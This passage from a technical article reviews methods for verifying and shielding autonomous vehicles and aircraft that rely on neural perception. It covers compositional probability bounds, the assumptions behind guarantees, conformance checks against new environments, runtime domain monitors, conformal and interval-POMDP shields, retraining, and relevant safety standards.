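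Pomalapally and colleagues tested this with a neural driving controller on seven routes made from straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts, with four requirements for each route. They generated 1,000 runs per kind of road and compared the resulting estimates with those from 1,000 runs of each whole route. The estimates differed by an average of 4 percentage points over the 28 cases. In eight cases they differed by more than 5 points, and in the worst by almost 12, which the researchers attribute to poor overlap between the pieces. Errors this large rule out any claim about failure rates near one in 10,000.

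When each kind of road was simulated for 15 minutes in parallel, the method produced 14.6 times as many runs as simulating a whole route for 15 minutes. Its estimates were also closer to their final values, with an average deviation of 0.029 compared with 0.039. When the four kinds of road shared the 15 minutes, the method's average deviation was 0.038, nearly the same as for the whole route. The advantage therefore comes from running the pieces in parallel and reusing them on other routes, not from the splitting itself.

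### Changing light and unknown routes

Engineers can also split a mission without simulating it, by using a probabilistic abstraction for each condition. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) define a scenario as a fixed number of steps under one condition, such as 20 steps of taxiing in bright light. PRISM calculates a summary of each scenario with two parts:

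- b(s), the probability of an error during the scenario if it starts in state s
- A(s, s′), the probability of finishing in state s′ without an error

If a second scenario follows the first, the combined summary is

b = b₁ + A₁b₂ and A = A₁A₂

The first formula adds the risk of failing in the first scenario to the risk of surviving it and failing in the second. In a small example with two states, a scenario that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, it fails with probability 0.1. Starting in state 1, two such scenarios in a row fail with probability

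0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

For the taxiing aircraft, Watson and colleagues sorted the labelled images into bright and dark. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The next table shows the highest error probability over 40 steps when the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and parallel to the centreline. An error again means leaving the taxiway or turning too far.

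| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Highest error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table in the last row in effect samples a new light level at every step. It overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and greatly understates it in the dark.

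Calculating the summaries for the aircraft took 80 seconds, and computing the error probability for each new sequence then takes a fraction of a second. PRISM alone needed 7 seconds for two bright scenarios and 482 seconds for 64, so the summaries only save time for long missions or many different ones.

Often nobody knows in advance how the light will change or which way the road will turn. Watson and colleagues therefore also derive a bound that holds for every order of scenarios. They look for a set φ of probability distributions over the vehicle's states with two properties. From any distribution in φ, each scenario must fail with probability at most ε. The states of the vehicles that don't fail must again have a distribution in φ. Any k scenarios in a row, in any order, then fail with probability at most

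1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

To find φ, they choose a value of ε and take all the distributions from which each scenario fails with probability at most ε. The Z3 solver then checks the second property. If it doesn't hold, they try a larger ε.

In the example with two states, φ can contain all distributions that put at most 70% in either state. The paper gives ε = 0.15 for this set, but a scenario that starts with 70% in state 1 fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. With ε = 0.17, the bound on the probability of failure over ten scenarios is 84%, and the true probability from that start is 80%.

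The gap can be much wider in practice, because the rule assumes that every scenario begins from the worst distribution in φ. Watson and colleagues applied it to the aircraft and to a model of an F1Tenth car, a small racing car that steers by LiDAR along straights and turns. With their values of ε, the bounds for four scenarios in a row are:

| Vehicle | Scenarios, in any order | ε | Bound for four scenarios |
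|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Bright only | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| Aircraft | Bright or dark | 0.306 | 76.8% |
| Car | Straight only | 0 | 0 |
| Car | Right turns or straight | 0.13 | 42.7% |
| Car | Any | 0.74 | 99.5% |

By comparison, the exact calculation gives a failure probability of at most 6.9% for four right turns and 33.8% for four left turns, if the car has at least a 90% chance of starting in the middle of the track and facing forward. The bounds in the table are higher partly because they also cover less favourable starts. A bound of 99.5% is useless, but the result for straight roads shows that the modelled car never fails, however long the track.

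Simulation can't give a bound for every order in this way, because each order needs a probability before it can be sampled. Watson and colleagues' method still assumes independent errors within each condition and uses a coarse model of the motion. In its racing example, the car always has correct information about which kind of track segment it is on. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute probabilities literally and consider comparisons more useful, such as the finding that this car is much safer on a clockwise track than on an anticlockwise one.

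## From a proof about a model to a claim about the real vehicle

A proof or a computed failure probability describes a model. It also applies to the vehicle if certain assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings are true. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write this as an implication:

(the model satisfies the guarantee) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system satisfies the guarantee in its real environment)

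If an assumption fails, the vehicle may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think so.

A survey of 104 papers on control, verification and run-time protection, published between 2014 and 2024, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each assumption with one or more topics. About 54% of the labels concerned the mathematical model, mostly simplifications of the system. Sensing and perception together received 8.5%, and the properties of neural networks about 4%. Perception assumptions also made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting performance guarantees.

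Part of this imbalance may come from how assumptions were reported and counted. Li and colleagues warn that their broad label for simplifications may include some perception assumptions, and that authors may have left out others for lack of space. Still, nobody can test an assumption that a paper doesn't state. One surveyed paper states an assumption that can be tested. Its safety proof requires that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing, and a program on the vehicle can count the missing ones.

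### What has to stay true

The labelled images have to represent the situations the vehicle will meet. Images from one 200-metre stretch of runway are weak evidence of how accurate the estimates will be on a runway with different markings. Engineers can check for this problem by collecting labelled images at the new site and comparing the error rates state by state. Unlabelled images can show that the scenery has changed, but engineers need the true positions to find out whether the estimates have become worse.

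Even if the data include every condition, a detector's error rate can change when the mix of conditions does. Suppose it misses an obstacle in 1% of bright frames and 20% of dark ones. If 10% of frames are dark, it misses 2.9% overall. If half are dark in winter, it misses 10.5%. Logging the light level would reveal the change in mix without any labels.

The network also has to make the same errors on simulated or generated images as on real camera images. Engineers can test this by photographing the scene from surveyed positions, rendering the same views and comparing the network's estimates on the two sets of images. If the estimates match in dry weather, engineers still need a separate test for rain.

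Errors in the dynamics model can matter as much as errors in perception. The braking car from the benchmark needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. If a wet road halves its deceleration, it needs about 113 m, and a proof for the dry road does not apply. This error is easier to detect than a perception error because the vehicle can compare its measured deceleration with the model's prediction.

Finally, the network on the vehicle has to be the one the engineers analysed. A checksum can confirm that the weights are the same, but the outputs can still change if the vehicle's computer uses lower numerical precision, or if someone replaces the lens or the image-cropping software.

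Li and colleagues found that many safety guarantees also hold only for a stated set of starting states. They recommend that researchers report how much a guarantee weakens as that set grows or the sensors get worse, so that an engineer could see whether a small violation of these assumptions would reduce safety slightly or eliminate it.

### Measuring how well a verified model fits somewhere else

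Peper and colleagues calculate how well a verified model fits a new environment. They first divide the state space into small tiles and use data from the original environment to compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate in each tile. They build an interval Markov decision process from these intervals, and PRISM computes the lowest probability, 1 − β, that the vehicle meets its requirement.

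To find where the vehicle can go from a tile, the algorithm applies the controller and the dynamics at the corners of the tile and of the range of estimates. This could miss places the vehicle can reach, because a neural controller may choose an action in the middle of the range that it chooses at none of the corners. In the experiments, the model covered all the simulated behaviour and allowed about five times as many transitions as occurred.

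The validation step uses new data and Bayes' theorem:

1. Collect runs in the new environment, with the true states, and sort the estimates by tile.
2. For each tile, start with a prior that treats all possible combinations of estimate probabilities as equally likely.
3. Update the prior with the new counts. The result is a posterior distribution over the real probabilities in the new environment.
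4. Draw many combinations from the posterior. The share that lies inside all the verified intervals is the tile's conformance confidence.
5. Take the median over all tiles as the overall score, 1 − γ.

For a detector with a yes-or-no output, the calculation is short. Suppose that the verified model allows a detection probability between 0.80 and 0.95 in some tile:

| New images | Detections | Probability that the real rate is between 0.80 and 0.95 |
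|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 58% |
| 50 | 45 | 92% |
| 50 | 35 | 4% |

The detector does equally well in the first two rows, but ten images are too few to be confident about it.

Wider intervals are more likely to cover a new environment, but they also let the model checker consider worse cases, so the safety bound falls. Peper and colleagues show this trade-off by varying the confidence level of the intervals. A hundred times as many training images would make the intervals much narrower, and an environment that differs only slightly could fall outside them. The intervals account for sampling uncertainty, not for expected changes in light, so an engineer who wants the proof to hold under such changes has to widen them deliberately.

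#### The two case studies

In the first case study, a simulated agent travels from one corner of a 12 by 12 area to a waypoint. It knows its own position exactly but receives a noisy estimate of the waypoint's position. It must come within 2 units of the waypoint in 100 steps without hitting a barrier. Peper and colleagues collected 200 estimates in each of 576 tiles, and building the model took about two minutes. They verified that the probability of success was at least 0.69 from the far corner and at least 0.84 from the closest of the ten starting positions they report.

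They then shifted the estimates by a fixed amount and collected 1,000 runs for each shift. For this test, the verified model put the probability of success between 0.58 and 1. A selection of the results:

| Shift | Successful runs | Conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The score separates the two groups perfectly, but these cases are easy. Even at the smallest shift in the table, half of the runs fail, so an engineer would notice the problem by counting failures. Peper and colleagues left out shifts between 0 and 2.45, the range where a useful warning would have to work, because they couldn't say conclusively whether those environments still matched the model.

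The score is also not the probability that the whole model fits. For the safety bound to carry over with confidence 1 − γ, the real probabilities must lie inside the intervals in every tile at once, but with a median of 0.78, half of the tiles score 0.78 or less. Peper and colleagues state their theorem for their most conservative variant and chose the median for practical reasons, since a few tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result. Even the lowest tile score would be too high an estimate of that probability. The method updates each tile separately, so the probability that two tiles with a score of 0.78 both fit is 0.78² ≈ 0.61, and with 576 such tiles it is practically zero. The median can help detect large changes, but it cannot replace 1 − γ in the theorem.

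The agent may still be safe in the new environment. A probability slightly outside its interval may do no harm, especially in a tile the agent rarely enters. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating validation on the states that matter most for the verified result.

The second case study uses a camera. Peper and colleagues took the hill-climbing car that Waite and colleagues used, this time with noisy images. They used 1,008 tiles with 100 images each, and building the model took about five minutes. They proved that the car, starting at a position of 0.2 with a speed of 0.07, reaches the goal at 0.45 within 200 steps with a probability of at least 0.9991.

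That start is much easier than the usual one in the valley, because the car is already moving towards the goal at its top speed and could get there in about four steps. Verifying harder starts would require smaller tiles or a better way of choosing them, which they name as the method's main limitation. They also note that measuring conformance separately in every tile takes a lot of data. On a real taxiway, someone would have to record the aircraft's true position for each image.

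### Noticing a change while driving

A model that fits in clear weather may not fit in fog, so some checks have to run on the vehicle. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that not every verified property can be monitored at run time. Perception contracts, for example, refer to the true state, which the vehicle can only estimate. The paper also notes that a monitor is valid only if the signals it reads represent the physical situation correctly.

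A domain monitor instead checks whether the vehicle is still in its operational design domain. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, learn such monitors without looking inside the network. The monitor uses a sequence of quantities that the vehicle can observe to predict whether it is about to leave the domain. A warning at the boundary may come too late, since the braking car needs almost four seconds to stop from 30 m/s.

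Counterexample-guided learning builds such a monitor from simulated runs. A Scenic program generates varied scenes, the simulator runs the vehicle in them, and each run shows whether the vehicle stayed safe. A learning algorithm fits a monitor that predicts these outcomes from the observable quantities. Further tests search for runs in which the monitor is wrong, and the algorithm adds them to the data and learns again. Torfah and Seshia applied their method to a driving system.

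A false alarm from the monitor stops a vehicle that could have continued, while a missed alarm lets it drive on in conditions where the network is unreliable. Testing can estimate how often each error occurs, but only for conditions that the Scenic program describes and the simulator can render. The monitor also needs access to the quantities that affect the network's reliability. If a low sun makes the network fail, a monitor that receives only the speed and steering angle cannot warn of it.

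### Shields based on conformal prediction

A shield blocks individual actions instead of stopping the vehicle. An ordinary shield requires the vehicle's true state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) adapts shielding to a vehicle that has only its network's estimate of that state.

The method starts with an ordinary shield. For each state and action, PRISM calculates the lowest achievable probability of an accident within the next five steps, and the shield allows the action if this probability is at most λ. Conformal prediction then makes the network output a set of states, which contains the true state with a chosen probability. The new shield allows an action only if the ordinary shield would allow it in every state of the set. If the set contains both "far left" and "far right", there might be no allowed action, and the vehicle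 would be stuck. It could then take another picture or call a person.

The formal guarantee is weaker than one might expect. Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for the ordinary shield with perfect perception. If the vehicle never gets stuck, the probability of an accident within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 0.1, this is 41% for 5 steps and 96% for 30. For imperfect perception, the paper aims to guarantee that each allowed action is acceptable with the chosen probability, but doesn't prove it, because the calibration images come from a vehicle that acts at random, not from one with the shield switched on. The paper suggests recalibrating with data from the shielded vehicle and repeating the process, but leaves this to future work.

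They tested the shield on a simulated version of the taxiing problem, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They used 5,500 images, 15% of them for calibration, and the network classified each image as one of 15 combinations of position and heading. When they required the sets to contain the true state 95% of the time, the robot completed more runs than with an ordinary shield, which treats the network's output as correct. At 99% and 99.5%, the robot had fewer accidents but got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

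Model checking the complete system over 30 steps took between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds. The shield can become too large, since 15 states form 32,767 possible sets. Scarbro and colleagues therefore suggest calculating the allowed actions during operation, only for the sets that occur.

### Shields that remember earlier estimates

The conformal shield treats each image separately. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) also uses the history. It models the vehicle as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the controller doesn't observe the state but can keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. The network's error rates are known only as Clopper-Pearson intervals, so the shield has to keep a set of beliefs.

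Suppose that a vehicle is either left or right of the centreline, and that the shield puts the probability of "left" between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now outputs an estimate that occurs with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the vehicle is on the left, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is on the right. By Bayes' theorem, the lowest and highest possible values for "left" are then

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

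0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87

In Scarbro and Mangal's small example, if an action is safe only on the left, the shield allows it when the threshold β is 0.5 but blocks it when β is 0.6.

With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, so the shield encloses it in a box defined by a lowest and a highest probability for each state. It finds these limits by solving at least two linear programs per state after every image. The box may also contain impossible beliefs, which makes the shield stricter but never less safe.

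If the vehicle starts in the safe region and takes only allowed actions, the probability that it stays safe for H steps is at least

(βγ)ᴴ

where γ is the lowest probability that an action approved by the ordinary shield keeps the vehicle in the safe region for one step. The bound holds with a chosen confidence in the data behind the intervals. In the experiments γ was 1, so for β = 0.95 and 20 steps the guarantee is 0.36. To guarantee 99%, β would have to be about 0.9995, and the shield would probably block almost everything.

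For the taxiing aircraft, Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields over 20 steps. The table gives the setting with the fewest failures for each, based on 200 runs per setting:

| What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest estimate only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| History and measured error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| History and a sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
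| History and a box around all beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

Only the last shield has the guarantee, yet a quarter of its runs still failed at a threshold of 0.90. At 0.95, which should be safer, 34% failed, so chance probably plays some part in these rankings. Another method, which tracks which states are possible but not how probable they are, blocked almost every run from the start.

The box justifies its extra computation only for some systems. When the network's output almost identifies the state, as for a cart that balances a pole, every shield tested completed 97% to 99% of runs. For a robot on a grid with 50 states and three possible observations, the box reduced failures from 16% to 6% but raised the share of stuck runs from 52% to 80%. On a problem with 344 states, it was too slow to use. The simplest shields decide within microseconds and the sampling method within a second,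 but the box was two to five orders of magnitude slower because of its linear programs.

Scarbro and Mangal also ran the conformal shield on the taxiing problem, using the network outputs from the earlier study. At its safest setting, 12.5% of runs failed, 85.5% got stuck, and 2% were completed. With the box, 32% failed, 46% got stuck, and 22% were completed, so no aircraft could operate with either the shield or the box.

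A new controller takes the vehicle to different states, which can break the conformal shield's guarantee but not the interval shield's, because the intervals apply to each state separately. Fog changes the error rates within states, so the interval shield's guarantee holds only if the new rates stay inside the old intervals. Peper and colleagues try to check this same condition with new data.

### Replacing the network

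A proof about a network doesn't cover a retrained version of it, because retraining changes the weights and can change the network's estimate for any image. The new version may be more accurate on average but make more errors at the edge of the taxiway.

After retraining the network, how much work engineers have to repeat depends on what the proof used in place of the camera. If the analysis included the network, as with a geometric camera model or an image generator, they have to run the verifier again, which took more than a thousand GPU-hours for the greyscale braking benchmark. With a perception contract, the proof of correctness still holds because it doesn't involve the network, and they only have to retest whether the network conforms to the contract. With an interval model, they can run the new network on labelled images and check whether its error rates still fall within the verified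 intervals. Both tests need images that weren't used for retraining.

A proof with room to spare can also survive a small change. In the invented centreline example, the estimate was wrong by at most 0.5 m plus 0.4 times the distance from the centreline. If the new network's estimates differ from the old ones by at most d metres on every relevant image, the vehicle settles within

(0.5 + d) / 0.6

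metres of the centreline. The requirement of 1.5 m still holds for any d up to 0.4 m. Someone has to establish d for all the relevant images, though, and this raises the old problem of defining them.

Proofs about the network alone can reuse work from earlier proofs. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) saves intermediate sets from a robustness proof and checks whether they also work for a compressed version of the same network. This made verification up to 4.1 times faster. The speedup applies to local robustness of image classifiers, not to a vehicle in a closed loop, and compression usually changes a network less than retraining on new data does.

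### What regulators and standards ask for

The documents that guide approval of learned perception call for much broader evidence than a proof. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working detector fails to recognise a pedestrian. It calls for developers to look for dangerous scenarios, including ones not yet identified. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough. A closed-loop proof could be part of that evidence.

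The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. Applicants have to define the operational design domain and show that their data are complete and representative of it, which is the first of the assumptions above. SAE and the European body EUROCAE are working together on ARP6983 to standardise how companies develop aviation products that use machine learning.

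In 2023 EASA also published a report with Collins Aerospace, ForMuLA, on how formal methods could help meet EASA's requirements for machine learning. The report's example is a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft equipment and doesn't use camera images.
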